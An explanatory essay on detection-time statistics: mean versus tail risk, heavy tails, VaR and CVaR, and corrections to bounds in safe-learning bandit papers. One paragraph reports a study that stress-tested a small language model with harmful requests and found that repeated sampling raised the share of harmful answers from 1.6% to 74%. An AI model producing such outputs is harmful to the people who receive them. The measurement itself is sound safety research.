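# Why a finite expected time to safety can still hide unacceptable tail risk

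## What a finite expected time to safety says

An unsafe condition is a state of a system that does harm until somebody finds it. A pump with a worn seal is in an unsafe condition, and so is a software agent that occasionally deletes files its user wanted to keep. The theory of safe learning studies procedures that look for such conditions by trying an action, recording what happens, and dropping the action once the evidence against it is strong enough. Some of these procedures are proven to find every unsafe action in finite expected time. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proves a theorem of this kind for a set of machines, some of which fail too often.

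A theorem that guarantees a finite expected time to safety is useful, but it leaves open how likely a very long delay is, and the harm happens during the delay. Anyone relying on such a theorem needs to know which delays the average rules out.

The *detection time*, T, is the time (or the number of trials) from the start of an unsafe condition until its discovery. T is random and may be infinite, since some conditions may never be discovered. When testing reveals the condition, T is a *stopping time*, which is a random time at which a procedure halts based only on the observations so far. For example, "stop at the third failure" defines a stopping time, but "stop one trial before the third failure" does not, because following that rule would require knowing the next trial's result in advance.

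The *tail probability*, P(T > t), is the chance that the condition is still undiscovered at time t. The other quantities can all be computed from the curve of P(T > t) against t. The median is the time at which the curve passes one half. The 99% quantile is the time at which it passes one in a hundred, so 99 conditions in 100 have been discovered by then. The mean, or expected detection time, E[T], is the area under the curve. If T counts trials, this area is the sum P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + ..., because a delay of five trials counts once in each of the first five terms and not in the rest. The *detection rate*, which reliability engineers call the hazard rate, is the chance of detection in the next step or unit of time, given none so far.

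Curves with very different shapes can enclose the same area. One can fall steeply and then trail off in a long thin tail, while another falls more gently but is practically zero soon afterwards.

Sometimes the mean time to removal is enough to determine the tail risk. In the simplest case that Castellano and colleagues treat, a safe machine never fails, so their procedure removes a machine at its first failure. Suppose an unsafe machine works with probability μ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it survives t trials is μ^t, and the mean number of trials before removal is 1/(1 − μ). A machine with a 1% chance of failing on each trial therefore lasts 100 trials on average, and its chance of lasting beyond 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or 0.000043. The mean determines this chance because independent trials with a constant failure rate always produce a geometric distribution. Their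 fuller procedure tolerates occasional failures, and it guarantees an upper bound on the expected number of trials. In a simulation, it removed most unsafe machines before they reached that bound, but Castellano and colleagues note that a small number needed longer testing.

### Four promises about the detection time

Promises about T come in four kinds:

1. *Sure detection*: T is finite with probability one, P(T < ∞) = 1.
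2. *Finite mean*: E[T] < ∞, sometimes with a figure that E[T] does not exceed.
3. *Deadline guarantee*: P(T > t) ≤ δ, for one stated time t and one stated probability δ.
4. *Exponential tail*: P(T > t) ≤ Ce^(−ct) for every t, with constants C and c above zero.

Computer scientists who study programs that make random choices use nearly the same list. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (Chatterjee, Fu and Goharshady, 2016) distinguishes programs that halt with probability one, programs whose expected running time is finite, and programs with a "concentration bound", a time beyond which the chance of still running falls exponentially. Roughly, the guarantees get stronger down the list, though the deadline guarantee does not quite fit the order.

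A finite mean implies that detection is certain, because if T had even a one-in-a-billion chance of being infinite, its average would be infinite too. Certain detection doesn't imply a finite mean. The standard counterexample is a random walk, where return to the starting point is certain but the expected return time is infinite. A walker tosses a fair coin repeatedly, stepping right on heads and left on tails, and T is the time of the first return to the starting point. After one toss the walker is one step from the start and has some chance r of ever getting back. Half the time the next toss returns the walker to the start. The other half of the time the walker is two steps away and must get one step closer twice, which happens with probability r². So r = 1/2 + r²/2, which rearranges to (r − 1)² = 0, so r = 1 and the return is certain.

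Now let m be the expected number of tosses from one step away. The same reasoning gives m = 1 + (1/2)(2m) = 1 + m, which no finite number satisfies. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a drunk man on a long narrow street, who is certain to get back to the pub although his expected return time is infinite. The chance that the walker is still out is about 8% after 100 tosses, 0.8% after 10,000 and 0.08% after a million. Waiting a hundred times longer cuts the risk only tenfold. The expected time is the sum of these probabilities over all tosses, and they fall too slowly for the sum to be finite. If a monitor's suspicion score drifts neither up nor down while the system misbehaves, the monitor can likewise be certain to raise the alarm eventually but take infinitely long on average.

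*Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) shows that when an outside scheduler makes some of a program's choices, the expected running time can be finite for every scheduler while no single number bounds it for all of them. The same is true of machines that leave at their first failure. Their mean time to leave is 1/(1 − μ), which is 100 trials for a machine that fails once in a hundred and a million trials for one that fails once in a million. This mean is finite for every unsafe machine, but it can be arbitrarily large.

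A deadline guarantee has the form "halts by such a time with probability at least 1 − δ". It gives numbers that a person with a schedule can use, but it promises nothing about the remaining probability δ. Many algorithms that sample several options with noisy rewards until they can name the best one with confidence carry this kind of guarantee. One of them is Successive Elimination, which discards options as they fall behind. Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fixing the Loose Brake* that on some problems it has a positive probability of never halting. In one of their simulations, with one best option and two equal runners-up, every run that dragged on had discarded the best option and was left comparing the two equal ones. If an algorithm has a positive probability of never halting, its expected halting time is infinite, so a deadline guarantee doesn't ensure that the algorithm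 will eventually halt or that its expected time is finite.

An exponential tail implies the other three. Balagopalan and colleagues also proved this for a slightly looser definition, with a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Setting Ce^(−ct) equal to δ gives a deadline of t = ln(C/δ)/c for any chosen δ. The area under the curve is at most (1 + ln C)/c when C is at least 1, so the mean is finite and detection is therefore certain. Each tenfold cut in δ adds only 2.3/c to the deadline, or 230 days when c is 1/100 per day.

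### Three detectors with a mean of 100 days

Take three detectors, each of which finds an unsafe condition in 100 days on average.

The *exponential detector* has a constant detection rate of one in a hundred per day. Its tail probability is e^(−t/100), so P(T > 1000) = e^(−10), or about 0.000045.

The *mixture* has two kinds of defect, because tests expose some defects far more easily than others. Easy defects make up 99% of the total and take 50 days to find on average, while hard defects make up 1% and take 5,050 days. Each kind has a constant detection rate. The overall mean is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 5,050 = 49.5 + 50.5 = 100 days, so the hard 1% contributes about half of it. By day 1,000, almost all the easy defects have been found, but 82% of the hard ones remain. P(T > 1000) is about 0.008, and the easy defects contribute only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of that.

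The *Lomax detector* follows a power law. Its tail probability is (1 + λt)^(−κ) in the notation of William & Mary's *Lomax Distribution*, with shape κ = 1.5 and scale 1/λ = 50 days. The mean is 50/(1.5 − 1) = 100 days, and the variance is infinite. P(T > 1000) is 21^(−1.5), or about 0.010. The detection rate is 1.5/(50 + t) per day, which starts at 3% and falls to 0.14% by day 1,000.

| | Exponential | Mixture | Lomax |
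|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (days) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation (days) | 100 | 711 | infinite |
| Median (days) | 69 | 35 | 29 |
| 99% quantile (days) | 461 | 363 | 1,027 |
| 99.9% quantile (days) | 691 | 11,628 | 4,950 |
| P(T > 1000) | 0.000045 | 0.0082 | 0.0104 |
| Expected further wait if undiscovered at day 1,000 (days) | 100 | 5,050 | 2,100 |

The exponential detector has the longest median detection time, and the other two find half of all defects in about half that time. But by day 1,000 the exponential detector does best. A defect is then about 180 times as likely to remain undetected under the mixture as under the exponential detector, and about 230 times as likely under the Lomax detector. Out of 10,000 defects, the expected number still undetected on day 1,000 is less than one for the exponential detector, 82 for the mixture and 104 for the Lomax detector.

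Checking one quantile as well as the mean is not enough either. The mixture has the best 99% quantile of the three detectors, so a buyer who compared them on their means and 99% quantiles would choose it. But its 99.9% quantile is almost 32 years, compared with less than two years for the exponential detector.

The last row of the table concerns a defect that has gone undetected for 1,000 days. Under the exponential detector, the expected further wait is still 100 days, because the past wait doesn't affect it. Under the Lomax detector, the expected further wait from day t is 100 + 2t days, so it grows each day the defect isn't found. Under the mixture, such a defect is almost certainly one of the hard ones.

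The mixture also shows that an exponential tail guarantees little unless its constants are specified. The mixture has an exponential tail, since P(T > t) ≤ e^(−t/5050) for every t, but at day 1,000 that bound is still 0.82. The Lomax detector has a *heavy tail*, meaning a tail probability that falls more slowly than any exponential, so no choice of C and c gives it an exponential bound. Yet from shortly after day 1,000 until about day 23,000, more than sixty years in, the Lomax detector is less likely than the mixture to have left a defect undiscovered. Whether a tail is heavy depends on its behavior as t goes to infinity, so over a system's working life the actual probabilities matter more than that classification.

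### What the mean proves by itself

Suppose somebody knows that E[T] is 100 days and knows nothing about the shape of the curve. One bound on long delays still holds. *Markov's inequality* states that for any T that cannot be negative, and any t above zero,

P(T ≥ t) ≤ E[T]/t.

The proof uses a quantity that equals t when T ≥ t and 0 otherwise. This quantity never exceeds T, so its mean, t × P(T ≥ t), is at most E[T]. Dividing by t gives P(T ≥ t) ≤ E[T]/t.

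With a mean of 100 days, the chance of a delay of 1,000 days or more is therefore at most 10%. This bound is about ten times the actual probability for the Lomax detector, twelve times for the mixture, and 2,200 times for the exponential detector.

No argument from the mean alone can improve on Markov's inequality. If an automatic check catches 90% of defects on day 0 and a full audit catches the other 10% on day 1,000, the mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 days, and P(T ≥ 1000) is exactly 10%, which equals Markov's bound. If the audit instead takes place on day 1,001 and catches 9.99% of defects, the mean is still 100 days, and nearly 10% of defects remain undiscovered after day 1,000. A sharper bound requires another fact about the detector, such as its variance or a lower limit on its detection rate.

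No single detector's tail probability can equal Markov's bound of 100/t at every t, because the area under that curve, which would be the mean, is infinite. A finite mean implies that the tail probability eventually falls faster than 1/t, in the sense that t × P(T > t) goes to zero. But the mean does not determine when this faster decline begins, and in the audit example it begins only after day 1,000.

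When the acceptable probability is small, knowing only the mean leads to a very long deadline. Suppose the mean detection time is 100 days and a planner wants the chance of an undiscovered defect to be at most one in a million. If the detection time is known to be exponentially distributed, the deadline is 100 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1,382 days. If only the mean is known, Markov's inequality gives a deadline of 100 million days, about 274,000 years. If a theorem shows only that E[T] is finite, without giving a value or an upper bound, Markov's inequality gives no deadline.

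## When the average detection time is enough

Some decisions depend only on the mean, so the weakness of Markov's bound on the tail doesn't affect them. Suppose a billing fault overcharges a company's customers by $100 a day until somebody finds it, and the company refunds every overcharge. If the fault lasts T days, the refund is $100 × T, so its expected value is $100 × E[T]. Two detectors with the same mean detection time therefore have the same expected cost, even if their curves have different shapes.

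### The case for averages

A company with forty faults can calculate the expected total detection delay by adding the forty mean detection times, even if the faults are related. Medians and 99% quantiles don't add in this way.

Averages are also comparatively easy to minimize. Quickest detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to raise an alarm soon after a stream of data changes. Its most common objective is a short average delay with a limit on false alarms (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). If harm is proportional to delay and the change is equally likely to arrive at each step, the best rule is to keep updating the probability that the change has already happened and raise the alarm when it crosses a fixed threshold. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*,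 shows that much of this simplicity depends on harm being proportional to delay. Under other harm functions, the rule may also have to track how long ago the change could have happened, and for some of them no finite set of running totals is enough to compute the rule.

With many independent faults, the average also becomes a good forecast. For 10,000 billing faults with a mean detection time of 100 days, the expected total delay is a million days and the expected refund is $100 million. The standard deviation of the total delay is 1% of its expected value under the exponential detector and 7% under the mixture. The Lomax detector has infinite variance, but its average delay still settles at 100 days as faults accumulate, because the law of large numbers needs only a finite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) stresses that if the mean is infinite, the average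 of a growing sample grows without limit. So a theorem that E[T] is finite gives a company what it needs to pool many losses of this kind.

Pooling requires independent detection times. If 10,000 customers run the same program with the same fault, they share one detection time, and the total delay of 10,000 × T is as unpredictable as a single delay. Pooling also requires someone who can absorb the losses until they average out, since a firm that goes bankrupt in a bad year doesn't benefit from the long-run average.

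### Expected harm

Let h(t) be the total harm from an unsafe condition that takes time t to find. The expected harm is E[h(T)], where T is the random detection time. If h is a straight line, h(t) = a + bt with b > 0, then E[h(T)] = a + bE[T], so minimizing the mean detection time also minimizes the expected harm.

The average detection time determines expected harm only if h(t), the harm from a delay of t days, is a straight line. Suppose one detector always takes 100 days and another takes 50 or 150 days with equal probability. Both have a mean of 100 days, but their expected harm is equal only if h(100) is halfway between h(50) and h(150). For the average to be enough in every case, the same must hold for every pair of delays and their midpoint, so h must be a straight line.

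For a smooth h, the expected harm is

E[h(T)] = h(0) + ∫ h′(t) P(T > t) dt,

where h′(t) is the extra harm per day at time t. Each day's extra harm counts only if the condition is still undiscovered, so the formula weights it by the tail probability. Liang proves a version of this for alarms about a change. If h′ is constant, the integral is a multiple of the area under the tail curve, which is the mean. If h′ rises with t, long delays get extra weight.

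Here is the expected harm for the three detectors with a mean of 100 days:

| Harm function | Exponential | Mixture | Lomax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit a day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One unit a day for 30 days, then no more | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| Square of the delay | 20,000 | 515,000 | infinite |
| Grows 0.5% a day from one unit | 2.0 | infinite | infinite |
| Grows 2% a day from one unit | infinite | infinite | infinite |
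| One unit if undiscovered after day 90 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| One unit if undiscovered after day 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.0082 | 0.0104 |

When the harm stops after 30 days, the Lomax detector is the best of the three despite its heavy tail, because it finds more conditions early and its very long delays do no more harm than a 30-day delay. A leaked password might fit this pattern, if thieves do all the damage they can in the first month.

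*Quadratic harm* arises when damage accumulates and all of it keeps doing harm. Suppose a fault corrupts one record a day, and every corrupted record does one unit of harm a day until somebody finds the fault. The total after t days is 1 + 2 + ... + t, or roughly t²/2. If we drop the factor of one half, the expected harm is E[T²] = ∫ 2t P(T > t) dt. For the Lomax detector, P(T > t) is close to 354/t^1.5 when t is large, so the integrand is close to 707/√t. The area under that curve grows without limit, so the expected harm is infinite.

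No real fault does infinite harm. The infinite answer means that the expected harm depends mostly on when the growth stops. The Lomax detector's expected harm is about 67,000 if growth stops after ten years, about 250,000 after 100 years, and about 830,000 after 1,000 years. Chen and Wang warn that cutting off a heavy tail to make its mean finite can give varying or even misleading results. Here, moving the cutoff from ten years to 1,000 raises the expected harm about twelvefold.

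Infinite expected harm also removes the benefit of pooling. Under the Lomax detector, the tail of T² follows a power law with exponent 0.75. When independent losses have tail exponents below 1, an extreme quantile of their total exceeds the sum of their separate quantiles. *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) studies tails heavy enough for this to happen at every quantile, so that spreading the risk never helps. Chen and Wang's examples of such losses include those from cyber incidents, which have tail exponents between 0.6 and 0.7.

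*Compounding harm* is worse still. At 2% a day, harm reaches only 7.2 times its starting level by day 100, the mean delay. But under the exponential detector, the chance that the condition remains undiscovered falls by just 1% a day. The expected-harm formula adds up the product of the two, which grows by about 1% a day, so the sum is infinite. The expected harm is finite only if the detection rate exceeds the harm's growth rate. At 2% a day, that requires an exponential detector with a mean delay below 50.5 days. If the harm stopped growing at day 1,000, its expected value would be about 36,500 times the starting level, and half of that would come from the one condition in 22,000 that remains undiscovered that long.

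Halme and Koivunen suggest that a compounding penalty on delay may be appropriate for financial losses and for cascading failures in power grids and communication networks. They describe Poor's monitor, which minimizes such a penalty in the worst case by adding a fixed amount to its suspicion score at every step. In general, the faster harm accumulates, the earlier an alarm is justified. In Liang's numerical example, a false alarm carries a penalty of one unit. The best rule raises the alarm when the probability of a change reaches 17% if the delay penalty is half a unit per unit of time, and 1.1% if it is five units.

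### Irreversible harm

Some harm occurs all at once. A company that keeps backups for 90 days can restore files that a faulty agent deleted only if somebody notices within 90 days. If h is zero up to a threshold t and equals H afterwards, the expected harm is H × P(T > t), which doesn't include the mean detection time.

If the company keeps its backups for 90 days, the exponential detector is the worst of the three. It has a 41% chance of missing the threshold, compared with 17% for the mixture. If the company kept its backups for 1,000 days, the exponential detector would be the best. All three have the same mean, so someone who knows only the means can't tell which to buy in either case.

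### The longest of many delays

Having many episodes makes the total more predictable, but it also makes at least one very long delay more likely. If a system has 1,000 independent defects, the chance that at least one is still undiscovered after 1,000 days is about 4% with the exponential detector and more than 99.9% with either of the other two.

*Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) derives the expected length of the longest delay when detection times are exponential. With 1,000 defects outstanding and a mean of 100 days each, the first discovery takes 100/1,000 days on average. Because the detection rate is constant, time already spent waiting doesn't affect the remaining wait. The next discovery therefore takes an average of 100/999 days, the one after that 100/998, and the last 100. The expected longest delay is the sum of these times, 100 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1,000), or about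 750 days.

For power-law tails, the expected maximum of n delays grows as n^(1/κ), where κ is the shape parameter. *Extreme bandits* (2026) derives the constant that multiplies this term. With κ = 1.5 and 1,000 defects, the expected maximum is about 13,300 days, or more than 36 years. Rare extremes inflate this average, and the median longest delay is about 6,300 days. The mixture's expected maximum is slightly higher than the Lomax detector's, at about 14,500 days, because about ten of its 1,000 defects are hard ones. Going from 1,000 defects to 10,000 adds only 230 days to the expected maximum under the exponential detector, but multiplies it by 4.6 under the Lomax detector.

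The expected total delay is 100,000 days for all three detectors, but a single defect accounts for about 13% of it with the Lomax detector, compared with less than 1% with the exponential detector.

AI systems in wide use reach this scale quickly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query and answers a million queries a day, it produces one harmful output a day on average. They also sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

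### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Banks and insurers use two standard summaries of the tail, and both apply to detection times. One is the *value at risk* (VaR), which at level 99% is the 99% quantile of T. A deadline guarantee P(T > t) ≤ δ holds exactly when the VaR at level 1 − δ is at most t.

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), or expected shortfall, is the average of T over the worst 1% of cases. When T has a continuous distribution, CVaR equals E[T | T ≥ VaR]. Some authors label both measures by the tail size, 1%, rather than the level, 99%.

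| | Exponential | Mixture | Lomax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR (days) | 461 | 363 | 1,027 |
| 99% CVaR (days) | 561 | 5,070 | 3,180 |

VaR doesn't measure the length of delays beyond it. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and object that portfolios with the same VaR can carry dramatically different risks. The mixture, for example, has the lowest VaR of the three detectors but the highest CVaR.

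Another objection to VaR is that the VaR of a total can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Under the mixture, two independent defects each have a 99% VaR of 363 days, for a sum of 726 days, but the 99% VaR of their total delay is about 3,540 days. One defect has a 1% chance of being hard, which the 99% level just misses, while two defects have almost a 2% chance of including a hard one. The CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. CVaR is also never lower than VaR, so a limit on CVaR limits VaR too.

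CVaR averages the worst delays, so it treats harm beyond the quantile as proportional to delay. The Lomax detector's CVaR is 3,180 days even when harm is quadratic in delay, which makes expected harm infinite. Applying CVaR to the harm h(T) instead of the delay T corrects this, but only if h(T) has a finite mean. *VaR at Its Extremes* (2025) notes that VaR exists for every loss distribution, while expected shortfall (CVaR) is infinite for losses with an infinite mean. CVaR also doesn't give the probability of passing a particular threshold, such as the last day on which a backup exists.

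### Does expected utility already count the tail?

A decision theorist might reply that none of this counts against averages. Expected-utility theorists recommend minimizing expected harm, E[h(T)], and recommend minimizing E[T] only when harm is proportional to delay. If h measures harm correctly, it already gives long delays their proper weight. The threshold case supports this reply, since in that case P(T > t) is an expected harm.

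The reply is correct, but it defends expected harm as the measure, and a theorem about E[T] does not bound expected harm when h curves upward. Using the reply requires knowing both h at long delays, where there may be no experience to draw on, and the tail of T over the same range. If the firm can absorb ten losses but not a hundred, h must describe the total loss across all episodes, because adding up separate values of h would leave out the harm from bankruptcy.

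Expected harm must also be finite. At 2% growth a day, exponential detectors with means of 60 and 100 days both have infinite expected harm, so the calculation can't separate them, although the first is clearly better because it is more likely to have found the condition by any given day. Chen and Wang suggest comparing such cases quantile by quantile and adding up the differences in harm. This method, adapted from the "overtaking criterion" in economics, picks the 60-day detector. Capping h also makes the expectation finite, but the cap may then largely determine the answer, as with quadratic harm.

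Setting a deadline requires less information, because h has to be known only up to the largest tolerable harm and the tail has to be bounded at only one point.

### Choosing a deadline and a probability

A planner can derive t and δ from a tolerable harm as follows.

1. Choose L, the largest tolerable harm from one unsafe condition, and find the time at which h reaches L. Subtract the time needed for repair, since harm continues after detection until somebody fixes the fault. The result is t.
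2. Estimate n, the number of unsafe conditions likely to arise over the planning period.
3. Choose ε, the acceptable chance that any of them outlasts t, and set δ = ε/n. This is safe even if the conditions are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances.
4. Consider what happens after t. If a late discovery could do far more harm than L, repeat the first three steps with a larger L and a smaller ε.
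5. Use the mean to budget for the ordinary harm before the deadline, if that harm is roughly proportional to delay.

Suppose harm starts at $1,000 and grows 2% a day, and the company can tolerate $20,000. Harm reaches that level on day 151. If repair takes 11 days, the company has t = 140 days to detect the problem. With 50 conditions and an acceptable chance of 1% that any of them is detected late, the acceptable chance for each is δ = 0.01/50 = 0.0002. A detector with exponentially distributed detection times meets this target if its mean is at most 16.4 days. If the company knows only the mean, Markov's inequality guarantees the target only if the mean is at most 40 minutes. An error in the growth rate changes the deadline only moderately. If harm grows 3% a day instead, it reaches $20,000 on day 101.

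Now suppose that $1 million would bankrupt the company, and that it accepts a one in 10,000 chance of this. Harm reaches $1 million on day 349, so the second deadline is 338 days, with δ = 0.000002. An exponential detector that meets the first deadline easily meets the second, which requires a mean detection time of 25.8 days or less. A Lomax detector with shape 1.5 needs a mean of about 23 hours for the first deadline and about two and a half hours for the second.

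## Reading a theorem on learning to be safe

A planner who has chosen a deadline t and a probability δ still has to find a detector that meets them, but many theorems about safe learning bound only the mean. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extends the 2020 work on failing machines. It bounds the mean detection time for several procedures and gives a deadline guarantee for some of them. For one procedure it bounds only the mean, but a tail bound takes a few lines to derive.

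### Slot machines that do damage

The setting is the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice named after slot machines. There are K machines, or *arms*. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees a *damage signal*, which is 1 if the pull did damage and 0 if not. Each pull of arm a does damage with a fixed probability μ_a, independently of every other pull. (The 2020 paper counted successes, so its μ was the chance that a machine worked.) In the strict version, an arm is unsafe if μ_a is above zero. M of the K arms are unsafe, and the player doesn't know which ones or how many.

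Algorithm 1 is the first-failure rule from the 2020 paper. The player pulls arms from a list of candidates and crosses each one off when it first does damage. An unsafe arm's mean number of pulls is now written as 1/μ_a instead of 1/(1 − μ).

*Exposure* is the number of times the player pulls an unsafe arm, whether or not the pull does damage. Its expected value is at most the sum of 1/μ_a over the unsafe arms. If there are 1,000 arms, and ten of them each do damage on 1% of pulls, the expected exposure is at most 1,000 pulls. In the long run, each unsafe arm does damage exactly once, so the total number of damages is always ten.

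The detection time T is the round in which the player crosses off the last unsafe arm. Bounding T requires two more assumptions. The first is a *detection floor*, μ_low, a lower limit on the damage probability of any unsafe arm. The second is that the player keeps exploring, meaning that when n arms remain on the list, each has a chance of at least λ/n of being pulled next. Choosing uniformly at random gives λ = 1. A player who pulls the best-paying arm nine times in ten and otherwise chooses uniformly has λ = 0.1.

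The exposure bound needs neither assumption, so the delay can be long without exposure being high. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound on T ten times larger but doesn't change the bound on exposure. Which one matters depends on whether harm comes from pulling an unsafe arm or from having one available.

### From a mean to a deadline

For Algorithm 1, Castellano and colleagues state that

E[T] ≤ (M + (K − M) log(M + 1)) / (λ μ_low),

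where log is the natural logarithm. With K = 1,000, M = 10, λ = 1 and μ_low = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 238,000 rounds. They add a corollary: multiplying this bound by 1 + log(1/δ) gives a deadline that T exceeds with probability at most δ. For δ of one in a million the factor is 14.8, and the deadline is about 3.5 million rounds.

The proof splits T into stages, one for each unsafe arm found. While j unsafe arms remain, the list holds K − M + j arms, and each round finds an unsafe one with probability at least λ j μ_low/(K − M + j). The mean length of the stage is at most the reciprocal of that probability. In the example the first stage takes 10,000 rounds on average. The last one takes 99,100, because the player is then looking for a single unsafe arm among 991. Adding up the stages gives

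E[T] ≤ (M + (K − M)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/M)) / (λ μ_low).

The proof is correct up to this point. The preprint's last revision, from February 2023, then replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/M with log(M + 1) on the grounds that the logarithm is larger, but it is smaller. For M = 10, the sum is 2.93 and the logarithm is 2.40. Keeping the sum gives a bound of about 291,000 rounds, which is also the exact mean when the player chooses uniformly and all ten unsafe arms are at the floor. The printed bound of 238,000 is therefore too low. Replacing the sum with 1 + log M would give a valid bound.

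The slip also affects the deadline. The printed deadline happens to hold in the example because the factor of 14.8 is larger than necessary, but it fails when only one of the thousand arms is unsafe. For δ of one in a million, the formula then gives 1.03 million rounds, but the unsafe arm has a 35-in-a-million chance of surviving that long.

The factor itself is correct and comes from Janson's *Tail bounds for sums of geometric and exponential variables* (2017). The length of each stage is a geometric random variable, the number of trials up to and including the first success. Janson proves that if X is a sum of independent geometric variables and X has mean m, then P(X ≥ cm) ≤ e^(1−c) for every c ≥ 1. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives c = 1 + log(1/δ).

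This inequality is simple because it uses only the mean of the sum. Janson also proves a sharper one that uses p, the smallest success probability of any stage:

P(X ≥ cm) ≤ (1/c)(1 − p)^((c − 1 − log c)m).

The tail of the total time falls at roughly the rate of the slowest stage. In the example, this is the last stage, which contributes only a third of the mean but largely determines how likely a very long delay is.

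A more direct argument, without the stages, gives a still better bound. In each round, an unsafe arm on the list is pulled with probability at least λ/K and, if pulled, does damage with probability at least μ_low. The probability that it is still on the list after t rounds is therefore at most (1 − λμ_low/K)^t, and the probability that any of the M unsafe arms is still there is at most M times that. This bound decays exponentially in t, and a reader can compute its constants. The table gives each method's deadline for the example.

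| Method | Deadline for δ = one in a million (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Markov's inequality and the corrected mean | 291 billion |
| Corollary as printed | 3.53 million |
| Corollary with the corrected mean | 4.31 million |
| Janson's sharper inequality | 2.03 million |
| Arm by arm | 1.61 million |
| Exact value, uniform choice, all unsafe arms at the floor | 1.60 million |

Someone using these formulas won't know M, but they can use K instead in the arm-by-arm bound, which raises the deadline only to 2.07 million rounds.

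A summary of such a theorem can easily omit the word "expected". Pitt Swanson School of Engineering's *Engineering Safer Machine Learning* (2023), a news release about the paper, describes an algorithm that detects all unsafe actions "within a limited number of rounds". No fixed number of rounds is enough for that, because after any number of rounds there is some chance that an unsafe arm hasn't yet done damage.

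### Arms that may do some damage

Almost all real machines fail sometimes, so Castellano and colleagues also treat a relaxed version of the problem, in which an arm is unsafe only if its damage probability exceeds a chosen limit μ. A single instance of damage no longer proves that an arm is unsafe, so the player needs a rule for deciding when an arm has done damage too often. For this, Castellano and colleagues use a *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), a method that Abraham Wald published in 1945.

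The test compares two hypotheses about an arm. The first is that the arm does damage with probability μ, and the second is that it does damage with the lower probability μ − ε, where ε is a slack that the designer chooses. After each pull, the player multiplies a running ratio by the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Wald's original test can end in favor of either hypothesis, but this version is one-sided. The player discards the arm if the ratio reaches 1/α and otherwise keeps testing it forever.

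Suppose μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05. The arm's score is the logarithm of the ratio, which starts at zero. Each damage adds log 2, or 0.693, and each harmless pull subtracts 0.054. The player discards the arm when its score reaches log 20, or 2.996, so even an arm that does damage on every pull lasts until the fifth pull.

An arm with a damage probability of 5% or less has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded, however long the test goes on. For an arm at exactly 5%, the ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Its expected value stays at 1, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

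For an unsafe arm, the stated bound on the expected number of pulls is

1 + log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε),

where kl(μ, μ − ε), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that one pull adds to the score when the damage probability is μ. Here it is 0.0207, and the bound is about 146 pulls. The reasoning is that a score that rises 0.0207 per pull on average needs about 145 pulls to rise by 2.996.

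This proof also has a slip, which appears in both papers. The score usually jumps past the threshold, and the proof allows for this by treating the last pull as an average one. But the score can cross the threshold only on a damage, which adds 0.693. Allowing for a full jump gives (2.996 + 0.693)/0.0207, or about 179 pulls. An arm right at the limit will cause up to 18 damages on average before the player discards it.

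The mean number of pulls can't be reduced much further. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that the mean is at least log(1/α)/kl, which is 145 pulls in the example, for any test with the same limit on false discards and the same certainty of catching unsafe arms.

The designer's choice of ε affects the delay much more than the choice of α. Cutting α from 5% to 0.1% makes false discards fifty times rarer and only doubles the bound, to 368 pulls. Narrowing the slack ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound to about 5,200.

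Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of rounds for a whole set of arms by M(K − M + 1)/λ times the bound for one arm. With ten unsafe arms among 1,000 and the corrected figure of 179 pulls, the bound is 1.77 million rounds. They give no guarantee that the relaxed rule will finish by a given deadline, for one arm or for many.

### The missing tail bound

Markov's inequality and a mean of 179 pulls show only that an unsafe arm has at most a 6% chance of lasting beyond 3,000 pulls. A much stronger bound, which neither paper contains, follows from the way the test works. If T is now the number of pulls before the player discards the arm, then

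P(T > n) ≤ α^(−1/2) ρ^n, where ρ = √(μ(μ − ε)) + √((1 − μ)(1 − μ + ε)).

The derivation has four steps.

1. Let L be the ratio after n pulls. If the arm is still on the list, L is below 1/α, so 1/√L is above √α.
2. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the mean of 1/√L divided by √α.
3. The pulls are independent, so the mean of 1/√L is a product of n equal factors, one per pull. For an arm with damage probability μ, each factor is μ√((μ − ε)/μ) + (1 − μ)√((1 − μ + ε)/(1 − μ)), which simplifies to ρ. It is below 1 whenever ε is above zero.
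4. A damage makes 1/√L smaller and a harmless pull makes it larger. An arm with a damage probability above μ therefore has a smaller factor, and the bound holds for it too.

In the example, ρ is 0.99537. The chance that an unsafe arm is still in use after 3,000 pulls is at most 4 in a million, and the bound falls to one in a million after about 3,300 pulls. For an arm that does damage on 20% of pulls, it falls to one in a million after about 410.

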